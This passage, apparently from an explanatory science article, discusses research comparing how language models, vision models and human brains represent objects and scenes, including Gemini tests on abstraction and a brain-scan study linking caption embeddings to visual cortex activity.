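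Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and pictures and which Google has since replaced. On the tests of abstraction, both models scored about the same as the better vision models or slightly higher, but well below the models retrained on human judgements. Training on language therefore didn't supply all the structure that retraining did.

In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. A language model's representations of the photographs' captions predicted activity in high-level visual areas. In a press release on the science news service idw, Doerig said that "human visual representations mirror how modern language models represent meaning".

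"Mirror" may overstate what a successful prediction shows. A caption records which objects are in a scene and what they are doing, and the visual areas may respond to the same facts without processing them as a language model does. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a broader test based on the convergence hypothesis. If models and brains approach the same representation, larger, more capable and multimodal models should match brain activity better. This trend would support a shared geometry, but Gröger's findings on width and depth are a reason to calibrate the scores first.

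Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so it isn't surprising that they pick up human judgements about which things belong together. Evidence about how those judgements are made would have to come from interventions. Researchers can change a model's activations and see which of its choices change. In people, they can at most stimulate a small region of the brain or study the effects of injury to it. No one can yet remove a single dimension, such as "related to food", to see whether a person then groups the lemon with the tennis ball.
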